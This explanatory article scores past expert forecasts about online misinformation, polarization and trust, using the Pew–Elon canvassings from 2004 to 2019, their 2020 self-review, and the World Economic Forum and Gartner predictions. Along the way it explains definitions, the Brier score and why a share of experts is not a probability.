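# How Past Expert Predictions About Online Misinformation Have Held Up

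## What was forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Since about 2004, technologists, consultancies and legal scholars have published forecasts of how the internet would affect truth, political division and trust. Many of these can now be compared with what happened. In the summer of 2016, the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina asked invited technologists and scholars whether people's trust in their online interactions would be strengthened or diminished over the next decade. Rainie and Anderson (2017), in *The Fate of Online Trust in the Next Decade*, reported that the largest group chose "strengthened". The decade ended in the summer of 2026, but whether that group was right depends on whose trust is measured, trust in what, and by which measure, none of which the organisers specified. Most of the older forecasts leave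 similar terms undefined.

The forecasts concern misinformation, polarization and platform trust. Researchers use each of these terms in more than one sense, so a forecast can come true in one sense and fail in another.

### Misinformation

Misinformation here means false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. Disinformation is the narrower term, for false information that someone spreads to deceive. Many researchers define these terms differently. According to the U.S. National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), the word "misinformation" has been used for centuries but still has no precise definition that researchers widely share.

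Researchers disagree about how to define misinformation. For *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (2023), Altay, Berriche and colleagues asked 150 academics who had worked on the subject to choose among six definitions. The most popular, with 43%, was "false and misleading information". Another 30% chose the same words with the condition that the sharer spreads the information unintentionally. In total, about 40% chose a definition with that condition, which leaves out deliberate falsehood. They included 57% of the experts who use qualitative methods and 30% of those who use quantitative ones. Yet 75% of the sample also agreed that lies are a form of misinformation, so some experts must have given both answers.

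They agreed about the extremes. Large majorities counted pseudoscience and conspiracy theories as misinformation, and 77% rejected satire. The middle ground divided them by discipline:

| Share agreeing that this is misinformation | Psychologists | Social scientists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72% | 51% | 36% |
| Hyperpartisan headlines | 64% | 49% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines | 54% | 57% | 22% |

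Psychologists and political scientists also disagreed about the 2016 US presidential election. Misinformation played a decisive role in it according to 54% of the psychologists, while 73% of the political scientists disagreed. Altay and colleagues checked whether this disagreement was linked to how the experts defined misinformation, but the results were inconclusive. They also asked whether belief in misinformation and conspiracy theories was higher than ten years before, and 32% of the experts agreed, 36% disagreed and 32% did neither. This split makes old forecasts harder to score, because asking experts cannot settle whether misinformation got worse.

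A later panel looks more united. Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024), in *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, found that their 42 experts, about half of them academics, broadly accepted definitions in which disinformation is deliberate and misinformation is not, though support for the misinformation definition was weaker. The difference from the earlier survey may be partly due to method. Kruger and colleagues asked people to rate one proposed wording after a group discussion, whereas Altay and colleagues asked theirs to choose among rival definitions, and people can accept a reasonable definition without preferring it. Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *On the same page?*, gave their 92 European experts a definition of disinformation before asking anything else, which keeps the answers comparable but cannot show what the experts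 would have meant unprompted. Definitions based on intent have gained ground. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) limits misinformation to falsehoods whose creators and spreaders do not know them to be false, and presents this as the sense that academics broadly accept.

The wider sense is better for scoring forecasts. Records of what people clicked and shared do not show whether they knew the content was false, so a forecast about unintentional falsehood alone would be almost impossible to check.

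The breadth of the definition matters as much as intent, because it largely determines how big the problem looks. In a 2020 study cited in a Pulitzer Center feature, fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Jon Roozenbeek, a researcher at King's College London, says in the feature that on such a definition "you don't really see it very much". Other researchers classify by source, counting any link to an unreliable website. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term, objects that this method misses everything that is not a direct link, including the half-truths that skilled propagandists use. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, instead looks for signs of manipulation in the claim itself. Its example is a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor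 who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The paper was credible and the headline technically true, but no evidence at the time showed that the vaccine had caused the death. The story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021. Counting links to unreliable sources or fabricated stories would miss it.

### Polarization and platform trust

Polarization here means affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Survey researchers commonly measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A voter who rates their own party 75 and the rival party 25 has a gap of 50. Ideological polarization, the distance between people's opinions on policy, is separate and can stay the same while dislike of the other side grows.

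The terms "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" describe what people see, not how they feel. An echo chamber is a setting where people meet mostly opinions they already hold, usually because they have chosen like-minded company. In a filter bubble, a term the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011, software does the narrowing, as a ranking algorithm learns what someone likes and shows them less of everything else. Experts' views on these are separate from their views on polarization. In the survey by Altay and colleagues, 65% agreed that people meet more opposing viewpoints online than offline, which is the reverse of an echo chamber. Yet the 438 researchers who answered the survey in *Trends in the Information Environment* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, reported that social media had made polarization worse.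 Both could be true, for instance if contact with opponents online helps make people dislike them.

Platform trust means how far people trust what they find on, or do through, online services. A person may happily bank on a phone yet believe nothing in a news feed. Some of the experts who answered the 2016 question complained about this. Bob Frankston, an internet pioneer, objected that "trust is not binary". Andrew Walls of the consultancy Gartner pointed out that many people who say they distrust Facebook still share the details of their lives with it. Other respondents in Rainie and Anderson expected people to use online services more out of resignation, because shops, banks and schools would leave them no alternative. One of them, Ebenezer Baldwin Bowles, predicted that trust would be strengthened, but as "blind trust". Rising use of online services is therefore poor evidence of rising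 trust. Surveys measure trust more directly, though imperfectly.

### Four claims inside one forecast

Forecasts about misinformation often combine four claims that each need their own evidence: that more false content will exist, that people will see more of it, that they will believe it, and that it will change what they do. For example, a prediction that fakes will flood the internet and wreck elections includes several of these claims.

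The number of fake videos online could rise a hundredfold while exposure, meaning how often people see them, hardly changes, because people have limited time and the videos may sit where few of them look. People who see false content don't necessarily believe it. They may scroll past it, laugh at it, or share it to complain about it. Survey answers are also weak evidence of belief, since only 47% of the experts in Altay and colleagues' sample agreed that people sincerely believe the misinformation they say they believe in surveys. Even a sincere belief may not change behavior. A voter who already opposes a candidate can believe a false story about that candidate and vote exactly as planned.

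Researchers have not studied the four equally. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (2023) reviewed 555 papers, published between 2016 and 2022, on experiments that exposed participants to misinformation. Most papers measured belief. Many researchers named behaviour as the pressing worry, but the review found little work that directly tested whether misinformation changes it. The most alarming forecasts, about lost elections and refused vaccines, therefore have the least experimental evidence for or against them.

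Forecasts often include a claim about cause as well. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists among common misperceptions that algorithms bear most of the blame for people's exposure to problematic content and that social media is a main driver of polarization. A forecaster could be right that polarization would rise but wrong that platforms would drive it, so the trend and its cause need to be scored separately.

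### Horizon, resolution criterion and baseline

The horizon of a forecast is the date by which the predicted event should have happened. Pew and Elon asked their trust question in the summer of 2016 about the next ten years, so its horizon is summer 2026. The collection of answers in Pew Research Center's *Shareable quotes from experts on the future of online trust* (2017) also has 2026 in its heading. A forecast without a horizon can never be proved wrong, because the event could still happen later.

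A resolution criterion is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. The trust question had none. It combined work, shopping, social connections and the pursuit of knowledge, so if trust in online shops rose while trust in online news fell, both sides could claim to be right. A resolvable version might be: "In 2026, the share of American adults who say in a named survey that they trust information on social media will be at least five percentage points higher than in 2016." This version specifies the population, the measure, the source and the size of change that counts. Anyone who scores an old forecast has to supply these details after the outcome is known, and can bias the result by choosing a convenient measure. The best protection is to stay close to the forecaster's own words and use more than one measure.

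The no-change baseline is the forecast that things will stay as they are. Suppose that 35% of people trusted some service in 2016, experts predicted 45% for 2026, and the true figure turned out to be 37%. The experts got the direction right but missed by eight points, while the baseline missed by two. The baseline is hard to beat for quantities that change slowly, such as trust. When something is already growing fast, such as the number of deepfakes (video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen), a forecaster can beat the baseline just by assuming that the growth will continue.

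### The Brier score

When forecasters give probabilities, the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. To calculate it, one subtracts 1 from the probability given to each outcome that happened and 0 from the probability given to each outcome that did not, then squares the results and adds them up.

A forecast of a 70% chance of rain implies a 30% chance of no rain. If it rains, the forecast's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain of the wrong outcome scores 2, the worst possible. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 whether or not it rains. Some forecasters count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every score, so the same rain forecast would score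 0.09 or 0.49. All Brier scores below sum over all possible outcomes, and scores calculated the other way need converting before they can be compared.

Forecasters can expect their best long-run score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If it rains on 70% of similar days, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. One who says 90% scores 0.02 on wet days and 1.62 on dry ones, for a worse average of 0.50, the same as someone who says 50% every time. Even the 70% forecaster scores 0.98 on a dry day without having made a mistake, so it takes a long series of forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

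### Why a share of experts is not a probability

Most of the older forecasts contain no probabilities. They come from expert elicitation, which means any organised way of collecting experts' judgements, and often from its loosest form, a canvassing, in which organisers send an opt-in questionnaire to a hand-built list. The result is the share of respondents who chose each answer. In 2016, for example, 48% thought online trust would be strengthened, 28% expected no change, and 24% thought it would be diminished.

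The 48% figure is the share of respondents who chose "strengthened", which does not mean that the average respondent thought the chance was about even. If every respondent had given "strengthened" a 40% probability and the other two options 30% each, the share choosing it would have been 100%. With three options, a person who picks the most likely one must give it a probability of at least a third, and a person who picks another option can give "strengthened" at most a half. A 48% share is therefore compatible with an average probability anywhere between 16% and 74%.

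Changes in shares mislead in the same way. In IPIE's surveys, the share of experts who expected the information environment to worsen rose by 18 points between 2023 and 2025, to 72%. This may mean that experts became much more worried, or that many of them shifted only slightly, from just below the threshold for that answer to just above it.

The form of the question also affects what experts appear to think. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, asked 54 experts about government regulation in two ways. On a seven-point scale of effectiveness, 74% gave it five or more. When the same experts ranked five remedies, only 30% put regulation first, and 15% put it last.

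The shares of respondents who chose each answer can still be put into the Brier formula. For the 2016 answers, the score would be 0.41 if trust was strengthened, 0.81 if it stayed the same and 0.89 if it was diminished. A forecaster who gave each option a one-third chance would score 0.67. The calculation assumes that respondents were certain of their answers, or at least that their doubts cancelled out, and that they all answered the same question. It assumes that they reported what they expected rather than what they hoped for, but Oscar Gandy, an emeritus professor of communication, wrote that his own answer was "more hopeful than analytical". It also assumes that the respondents represent experts in general, though Pew Research Center warned in its note on the method that the results describe only the people who took part. A Brier score calculated from shares is therefore a rough illustration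 and should be labelled as one.

### The verdicts

For most of the older forecasts, a verdict in words is more honest than a number. A forecast has held up if, by its horizon, the best evidence on its specific claim points the way the forecaster said. It has failed if that evidence points the other way, or if the forecaster predicted a change and little changed. The verdict is mixed if only part of a compound forecast came true, or if good measures of the same thing disagree. A forecast cannot be resolved if its wording fits any outcome or if nobody collected the data. It is not yet due if its horizon is later than December 2026.

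A forecast is scored on the specific outcome it predicted. A surge in deepfakes would confirm a forecast that they would multiply, even if they swung no elections, but it would not confirm a forecast that they would swing elections.

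## What the Pew–Elon canvassings asked and what experts answered

The 2016 question about online trust is part of a long series. Elon University (2026) counts 49 reports it produced with Pew Research Center between 2004 and 2023. One canvassing could lead to several reports, so there were fewer canvassings. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Predicting the Internet*, counted 12 canvassings by the end of 2020.

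The series grew out of a history project. In 2001 Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's internet research, proposed that Elon collect early predictions about the internet, as the scholar Ithiel de Sola Pool had done for the telephone. Students of Janna Quitney Anderson, a professor at Elon, gathered more than 4,000 predictions from 1990 to 1995. According to Elon University, Rainie had expected a collection of "howlers", and the results surprised the researchers. Pew and Elon then asked many of the same people for new predictions.

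### How the organisers collected answers

*The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) described the first canvassing, which ran from September to November 2004. The organisers emailed just under 1,000 people, beginning with prominent names from the database of old predictions, and asked them to pass the invitation on. About 7% of the addresses were invalid, so even if everyone who received the email replied, more than 350 of the 1,286 respondents must have come some other way. People without an invitation code could enter a generic number to take part. About half of the respondents had been online since before 1993. Roughly a third had academic posts and another third worked for companies or consultancies.

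Nobody can calculate a response rate for a sample like this, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. The 68% "completion rate" that Fox and colleagues reported is the number of completed questionnaires divided by the number of times someone opened the link. They counted a questionnaire as complete after six questions, before the first prediction. This helps explain why 15% to 20% of respondents left each prediction unanswered.

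Later canvassings combined regular participants with newcomers. Anderson and Rainie (2010), in *The future of social relations*, reported that 371 of the 895 people who answered in the winter of 2009–10 were longtime experts who regularly took part. The other 524 came through other experts or their links with Pew, and the organisers also recruited on Twitter and Facebook.

Respondents chose from a short list of answers and then explained their choice in writing. In 2004 they read 14 statements about the next ten years and could agree, disagree or "challenge" each one. In 2009–10 they read "tension pairs", each made up of two opposite accounts of the year 2020, and had to pick the more likely account. From 2016 several questions offered three options: better, worse, or about the same.

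The organisers cared more about the written explanations than about the votes. In 2009–10, Anderson and Rainie told respondents that they would probably struggle with most of the choices, and hoped that this would inspire them to write. They also stated that the surveys record current attitudes and are not a forecast. A note under the 2007–08 results in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* describes the prediction as "composed to elicit responses", not as a formal forecast. In their 2020 review, however, the organisers treated the percentages as forecasts and asked how well they had fared.

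### Forecasts for 2014

The 2004 respondents judged a prediction that by 2014 most people would use the internet in a way that filtered out information challenging their political and social views, and that this would further polarize political discourse and make meaningful consensus on public problems difficult or impossible. Of the 1,286 respondents, 32% agreed, 37% disagreed, 13% challenged the prediction and 18% did not answer. Of those who answered, 39% agreed.

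Those who agreed mostly argued that people like to hear their own views and that technology would make this easier. Elon University's *The 2004 Survey*, a longer collection of the written answers, includes several respondents who thought this was already happening. Lois Ambash, a consultant, pointed out that CNN's audience had risen during that year's Democratic convention and Fox's during the Republican one. Another respondent cited Amazon, which recommended books similar to those a customer had just bought. Seven years before Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble", one anonymous respondent expected that most people would not understand the software and that the filtering would therefore be "surreptitious and insidious".

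The sceptics gave different reasons. Alexandra Samuel, then at Harvard University, thought people would also gather online around shared interests, such as the Red Sox or Labradors, and discuss politics there across party lines. Some replied that newspaper readers had always picked the paper that agreed with them, so the internet would add little. Others said the internet made opposing views easier to find. Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University expected polarization to continue but thought a clash of values caused it and the internet only contributed.

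Some answers did not fit the choices. One respondent accepted that people would filter but doubted that this would polarize them. The respondent suggested that the mass media's exaggerated version of opposing views might be what polarizes people, so ignorance could make them more tolerant. Another objected to the format, asking, "Suppose I think A and B will happen, but not C??" Fox and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several ideas in single statements. The 37% who disagreed therefore included people who expected the filtering but not its consequences.

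Another 2004 statement was that by 2014, groups of political and religious zealots, and groups advocating violence, would solidify and grow as tight personal networks flourished online. In response, 48% agreed, 22% disagreed and 11% challenged the statement. This is compatible with the filtering result, since a respondent could expect the fringes to grow without expecting most people to shut out other views. Many respondents said the internet would help peaceful groups just as much.

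The other statement was that the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and so increase trust in society. Among respondents, 39% agreed, 20% disagreed and 27% challenged it, a higher share of challenges than for any other statement that year. Many agreed that networks would grow but not that trust would. One respondent expected spam, "phishing" (fraudulent messages that imitate trustworthy ones) and rumours to work against trust. Another noted that trusting a seller on eBay does not mean trusting anyone in other matters.

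### Forecasts for 2020

In the canvassing of late 2007 and early 2008, respondents judged a prediction that people would be more tolerant by 2020, largely because the internet would expose them to more people unlike themselves. This tolerance would show in less violence, less sectarian strife and fewer hate crimes. Among 578 experts, 32% mostly agreed and 56% mostly disagreed. Among all 1,196 respondents, the figures were 33% and 55%.

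Many who disagreed argued that exposure does not produce tolerance. Jamais Cascio, a futurist, wrote that seeing more of one's "enemies" often increases hostility, especially if someone controls or manipulates what people see. Philip Lu of Wells Fargo expected isolated extremists to find each other. Some optimists sounded hesitant, such as the blogger Jeff Jarvis, who wrote, "One can only hope." Gary Kreps, a communication scholar, gave a fuller argument that people who learn about other cultures will recognise shared values and use them as a basis for cooperation.

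Only some of the 56% who disagreed with this statement expected tolerance to fall. Tom Vest, a network architect, disagreed because he thought people would on average be about as tolerant in 2020 as they were at the time of the survey. Fred Baker of Cisco expected wider understanding of other viewpoints but no more tolerance of fundamental disagreement. Others expected both tolerance and intolerance to grow.

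In 2009–10 the organisers asked about "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", an article by the writer Nicholas Carr. Respondents chose between two predictions for 2020. The first was that access to more information would have made people smarter and better at making choices. The second was that the internet would not have enhanced intelligence and might even have lowered the IQs of heavy users. Most chose the first, but the published figures differ. Anderson and Rainie gave 76% in *Does Google Make Us Stupid?*, Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV* (2010) gave "three out of four", and Vogels and colleagues gave 81%, with 16% choosing the opposite view.

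The 76% and 81% figures most likely describe different groups. Forno's mailing-list post *PIR Survey*, which reproduces the announcement, gives 76% for the full sample of 895. The 81% is probably the share among the 371 regular experts. Vogels and colleagues also used this narrower group for the tolerance question, reporting 56% rather than the 55% for all respondents. If this is right, about 72% of the 524 newcomers agreed, so the regulars were more optimistic than the people they had brought in.

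Most respondents who thought people would become smarter expected them to leave memorization to search engines and spend the time on analysis. Some respondents also gave early warnings about misinformation in their written answers. Gene Spafford, a computer security specialist at Purdue University, wrote that inaccurate, misleading and biased information often crowds out valid information online, and that people had not learned that popular information is not necessarily valid. Howard Rheingold, an author of books on technology, saw no reason to think that people would be less gullible in ten years. The percentages do not reflect these worries because respondents could not choose an answer that predicted both better access to information and worse information.

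The most one-sided answer in this round was to a question about personal relationships. Respondents imagined looking back from 2020 on their friendships, marriage and other relationships, and 85% chose the statement that the internet had mostly been a positive force on their social world. The share was the same among the 371 regulars and all 895 respondents. Many told personal stories, including of meeting a spouse online. The minority wrote that time online left less time for people they could meet in person, and that online friendships were mostly shallow.

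Anderson and Rainie summarised the result as a prediction that the social benefits of internet use would far outweigh the negatives, but the question was about the respondents' own lives. The respondents had chosen careers in technology and used the internet well, and Samuel found it unsurprising that people selected for their expertise in technology took a positive view. Even some of the optimists mentioned that people could silo themselves online and that the internet helped to spread intolerance, so a respondent could vote "positive" and still expect trouble for society.

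### Forecasts for 2025 to 2030

*Net Threats* (2014) covers a question the organisers asked in the winter of 2013–14, a few months after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. More than 1,400 people answered whether by 2025 there would be significant changes for the worse in how people get and share content online. About 35% said yes and 65% no. The organisers identified four threats in the written answers: political control by governments, the evaporation of trust as people learned more about government and corporate surveillance, commercial pressure on the internet's open structure, and overzealous efforts to deal with information overload. There is no percentage for the threat to trust because nobody counted how many respondents expected it.

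One canvassing in the summer of 2016 included both the question about trust and one about the tone of online debate. On the second question, 1,537 people answered whether bad actors, harassment, trolls and a general tone of griping, distrust and disgust would shape public discourse online more or less over the next decade. Of these, 39% expected the tone to get worse, 19% expected it to get better, and 42% expected no major change. The pessimists argued that anonymity brings out the worst in people and that platforms and politicians profit from anger. The optimists hoped that automated moderation, reputation systems and better-run communities would help. Some respondents warned that these remedies would bring surveillance and censorship.

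The question about trust drew 1,233 answers. The 48% who expected trust to be stronger by 2026 counted on better security and thought people would get used to living more of their lives online. Some hoped that blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, would let strangers deal with each other safely. Pessimists expected more hacking and surveillance, and thought the growing number of connected devices would give criminals more ways to break in.

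A year later, in the summer of 2017, the organisers asked about misinformation directly. Respondents chose between a future in which trusted methods would emerge to block false narratives and let the most accurate information prevail, and one in which the quality and truthfulness of online information would get worse. Of 1,116 respondents, 51% expected that the information environment would not improve by 2027, and 49% expected that it would. There was no middle option, so respondents who expected things to stay roughly as they were had to choose one of the two. In *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (2017), the pessimists mostly blamed human nature, saying people prefer what is convenient and confirms their beliefs, and they expected the producers of falsehoods to adapt faster than the people fighting them. The optimists expected better filters, new rules and better education,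 and pointed out that societies had coped with earlier upheavals in communication.

In the summer of 2019, Pew and Elon asked 979 people how the use of technology would affect core aspects of democracy and democratic representation by 2030. Almost half (49%) said it would mostly weaken them, 33% said it would mostly strengthen them, and 18% expected no significant change. Those who expected harm cited disinformation, the decline of journalism, and surveillance by companies and governments. Those who expected gains thought citizens would organise more easily, hold leaders to account and eventually learn to deal with the new tools. Elon University's *Experts Predict More Digital Innovation by 2030 Aimed at Enhancing Democracy* (2020) reports that 84% in the same canvassing expected significant social and civic innovation by 2030. Many respondents therefore expected both harm to democracy and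 a strong effort to repair it.

### Did the answers grow darker after 2016?

The organisers' later reports have gloomier headlines than the earlier ones. The table shows the shares that chose the more pessimistic and the more optimistic answer to each question. It includes a question about the next 50 years of digital life from Elon University's *Survey X, 2018-2019*, for which the Benton Institute's *Janna Anderson* page gives the split. It also includes a 2020 question, reported by Pew Research Center, about whether life in 2025 would be better or worse than when the pandemic began. The 2007–10 rows use the narrower group of experts.

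| Asked | Subject and horizon | Gloomier | Sunnier | Neither or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Filtering and polarization, 2014 | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| 2004 | Growth of extreme groups, 2014 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| 2004 | Larger networks and social trust, 2014 | 20% | 39% | 42% |
| 2007–08 | Social tolerance, 2020 | 56% | 32% | 13% |
| 2009–10 | Human intelligence, 2020 | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| 2009–10 | Own relationships, 2020 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
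| 2013–14 | Getting and sharing content, 2025 | 35% | 65% | – |
| 2016 | Tone of online debate, 2026 | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| 2016 | Trust in online interactions, 2026 | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| 2017 | Information environment, 2027 | 51% | 49% | – |
| 2018 | Digital life over 50 years | 25% | 72% | 3% |
| 2019 | Democracy, 2030 | 49% | 33% | 18% |
| 2019 | Social and civic innovation, 2030 | 16% | 84% | – |
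| 2020 | Life after the pandemic, 2025 | 47% | 39% | 14% |

The more pessimistic answer led on two of seven questions before 2016 and on three of five after, but the subjects also changed. On the questions about public argument and strife (filtering, extreme groups, tolerance, tone, the information environment and democracy), the more pessimistic answer led on all except filtering, where it trailed by five points. Experts were already pessimistic about these matters in 2004 and 2008. Both before and after 2016, they were optimistic about trust, innovation and the long run.

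The answers also depended on whether a statement was optimistic or pessimistic. In 2004 more respondents rejected than accepted a pessimistic statement about filtering, and in 2007–08 respondents rejected an optimistic one about tolerance. The first result looks like optimism and the second like pessimism, but both times respondents may simply have been rejecting a sweeping claim. In 2004 the organisers tried to include roughly equal numbers of good, bad and neutral predictions, but the items about politics don't show that balance on their own.

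The best evidence that experts changed their minds is the drop from the 81% who in 2009–10 thought that more information would make people smarter to the 49% who in 2017 expected the information environment to improve. But the first question concerned people's abilities and the second concerned defences against falsehood, so experts could believe both that Google makes people smarter and that nobody will stop false stories. Interviews for the 2020 review show that some experts did change their minds. However, none of these questions was asked twice, and different people answered each time, so the canvassings cannot separate a change in expert opinion from a change in the questions. Most of the apparent decline comes from the change in questions. The two 2016 questions were asked before that year's US presidential election, so they cannot show its effect.

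### The organisers' review of December 2020

At the end of 2020, Vogels and colleagues reviewed the four canvassings that had asked about that year. Rainie and Anderson had run the series from the start, so the organisers were assessing their own project. The review covers nine of the canvassings' 33 questions under eight topics, combining two questions on virtual and augmented reality. Vogels and colleagues wrote that they had "chosen" these trends but gave no rule for the choice. They left out the question about personal relationships, which had an 85% majority, and those about reading and writing, online anonymity and the open internet, although these had also come due. The review did not cover the 2004 forecasts about filtering and trust, which were for 2014.

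Their headline conclusion was that many forecasts were on the mark, while others had missed important influences on how technology would evolve. Their judgements on the individual topics are less favourable:

| Prediction for 2020 | Majority view | Judgement of Vogels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The internet will make people smarter | 81% agreed | Developed in a complex way |
| Social tolerance will advance | 56% disagreed | No explicit verdict; evidence of hate groups and polarization |
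| Norms will oblige tech firms to protect users from their governments | 51% agreed | Neither this nor the opposite scenario came true |
| English will displace some languages | 57% disagreed | Majority somewhat accurate, with large caveats |
| Virtual reality will be productive and addictive | 56% agreed | Has not quite happened |
| Augmented reality will be part of daily life | 55% agreed | Has not happened yet |
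| Work and private time will merge | 56% agreed | Indisputably true, apart from details |
| Cheap mobile service will reach everyone | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, very unequal prices |
| Institutions will be more responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed |

The majority was clearly right on one topic, roughly right on one and wrong on three, and the other four have no clear verdict. Even the clear success is doubtful. The prediction was that knowledge workers would willingly give up the boundary between work and personal time, and that this would be good for them. Vogels and colleagues called it true largely because COVID-19 had sent many Americans home to work, which was not a voluntary change.

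The original statement on tolerance named violence, sectarian strife, bigotry and hate crimes as its measures. The review instead cites a count of more than 1,000 American hate groups in early 2019, research on YouTube and worries about filter bubbles. A count from one year cannot show change over time. The dates for two topics, English and responsive institutions, also conflict between the review's summary and its detailed sections.

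For each topic, the organisers interviewed one or two of the original respondents, nine in all, and most of them were people whose views had held up well. Stowe Boyd, for example, is described as having "accurately saw" how complicated relations between governments and tech firms would become. The selection is still generous to the experts. Louis Nauges, whom Vogels and colleagues credited with anticipating the effects of mobile connectivity, had also predicted that by 2020 most mobile networks would offer at least one gigabit per second anywhere and at any time. The review's own figures are for coverage by 3G and 4G networks, which are far slower.

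In his interview, Cascio, who had argued against Carr in 2009, said that he had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion. He and other futurists had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind, equated the mind with intelligence, and focused on search engines and blogs. But interaction with other people turned out to be what mattered, above all on Facebook, which was very good at provoking strong reactions. He had also assumed that helping marginalised groups find each other was good in itself, forgetting that some groups are marginal because they are harmful. He was surprised by resistance to unwelcome facts and the growth of authoritarian movements.

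Yet a dozen years earlier, Cascio had answered the tolerance question by saying that exposure to one's enemies often increases hostility, especially under manipulation. Emotion came up in other answers too. In 2009–10, Larry Press of California State University expected changes in emotion and personality to be more marked than changes in intelligence, but the question was about intelligence, so his remark did not affect the percentages. The failure of foresight that Cascio described was partly a result of experts not being asked about emotion.

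Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had studied online groups since the 1990s, had disagreed with the tolerance statement and predicted more polarization at the extremes and a smaller middle. She told the interviewers that she had been very confident, but that events had still "greatly surprised" her because they were worse than she had foreseen. She had expected arguments to radicalize people online, but not that people would live in separate realities in their face-to-face lives, because she thought such a split needed the social distance of the internet. She had also not foreseen algorithmically personalized feeds, which hardly existed as a social force in 2008, or how far the owners of a cable news channel would go.

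In 2008, Boese warned against technological determinism and wrote only that the technology tends towards polarization if it tends anywhere. She later gave much of the blame to Fox News and described television and social media as one system. If polarization rose, her forecast of the trend was right, but in her later account the internet is only one of the causes.

A review of this kind can show how experts reason and what they overlook, but it provides little evidence of how accurate they were. The interviewers asked people in 2020 how confident they had been ten or fifteen years earlier, and nobody had recorded probabilities at the time to check the answers against. Nobody had set criteria for judging the predictions either, so the reviewers chose the evidence after they knew the outcomes. They also did not compare the experts with a no-change baseline. By the review's own judgements, someone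 who predicted little change by 2020 would have been right about English, virtual reality and augmented reality, and wrong about working from home. Most of the experts were right about English and working from home, and wrong about virtual reality, augmented reality and the tech firms.

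## Dated forecasts and bets, from fake news to deepfakes

Pew and Elon surveyed large groups, but companies, scholars and politicians also made forecasts about false content. Some gave a date, and one pair of researchers bet on the outcome. A dated forecast from a named source should be easier to score than a panel's vote if the forecaster was precise enough about what would happen.

### Digital wildfires

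The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, gave an early warning in its report *Global Risks 2013* (2013). One chapter covered "digital wildfires", false or provocative messages that spread through social media and do serious damage before anyone can correct them. The report compared this to shouting "fire!" in a crowded theatre, where people may die in the crush even if everyone learns the truth a minute later. It described the danger as greatest at moments of high tension and among like-minded people who resist correction. Its examples were from 2012, when about 30,000 people from the Indian state of Assam fled Bangalore after text messages warned that they would be attacked. The same year, a false tweet that Syria's president had been killed or injured raised the price of oil by more than a dollar before traders realised their mistake.

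The experts the Forum surveyed were less worried about misinformation than its editors were. In September 2012 the Forum sent more than 6,000 invitations and received 1,234 usable responses. Respondents rated 50 global risks from 1 to 5 for how likely each was in the next ten years and how much damage it would do. "Massive digital misinformation" scored 3.36 for likelihood (joint 32nd) and 3.24 for impact (40th). Severe income disparity ranked first for likelihood, and a major systemic financial failure ranked first for impact. The editors still chose digital wildfires as one of three cases for closer study, because they saw misinformation as central to a group of risks that included terrorism and cyber attacks. The press release, Wharton's *World Seen as More at Risk from Markets and Mother Nature* (2013), mentions the case but not in its headline.

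The chapter is better read as a description of a danger than as a forecast. The ten years ended in 2022, but we can't conclude that the editors saw further than their experts, because nobody defined "massive digital misinformation" and a score of 3.36 on a five-point scale is not a probability. On a loose reading, the Bangalore panic had already fulfilled the warning before the Forum published it. The ranking was also a poor guide to what came next, since the same respondents put vulnerability to pandemics 40th for likelihood, seven years before COVID-19. The Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, wrote in the preface that nobody could predict when or how such risks would appear.

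### Gartner's predictions

The consultancy Gartner (2017) was much more specific. In October 2017 it published ten dated predictions for IT managers, two of them about false content. It predicted that by 2022 most people in mature economies would consume more false information than true information, and that by 2020 AI's creation of "counterfeit reality", or fake content, would outpace AI's ability to detect it, "fomenting digital distrust". CIO Insight's *Gartner's Strategic Predictions for 2018 & Beyond* (2017) reports a third prediction, that by 2020 a major country would pass laws or regulations to curb the spread of false information, and a fourth, that commercial projects to detect fake news would increase tenfold by 2018. Nobody can check the fourth without a count of the projects that existed in 2017.

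Gartner's forecast for 2022 includes a number, but Gartner did not define false information or say what share people were consuming in 2017. On a narrow definition, such as fabricated news, the forecast was wrong by a wide margin. Fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' media diet in the 2020 study mentioned earlier, and even a hundred times that share would be only 15%. Gartner warned that the problem extended far beyond news, to any digital content that is not a factual or authentic representation. That could include films, games and retouched holiday photographs, in which case the forecast might already have been true when Gartner made it.

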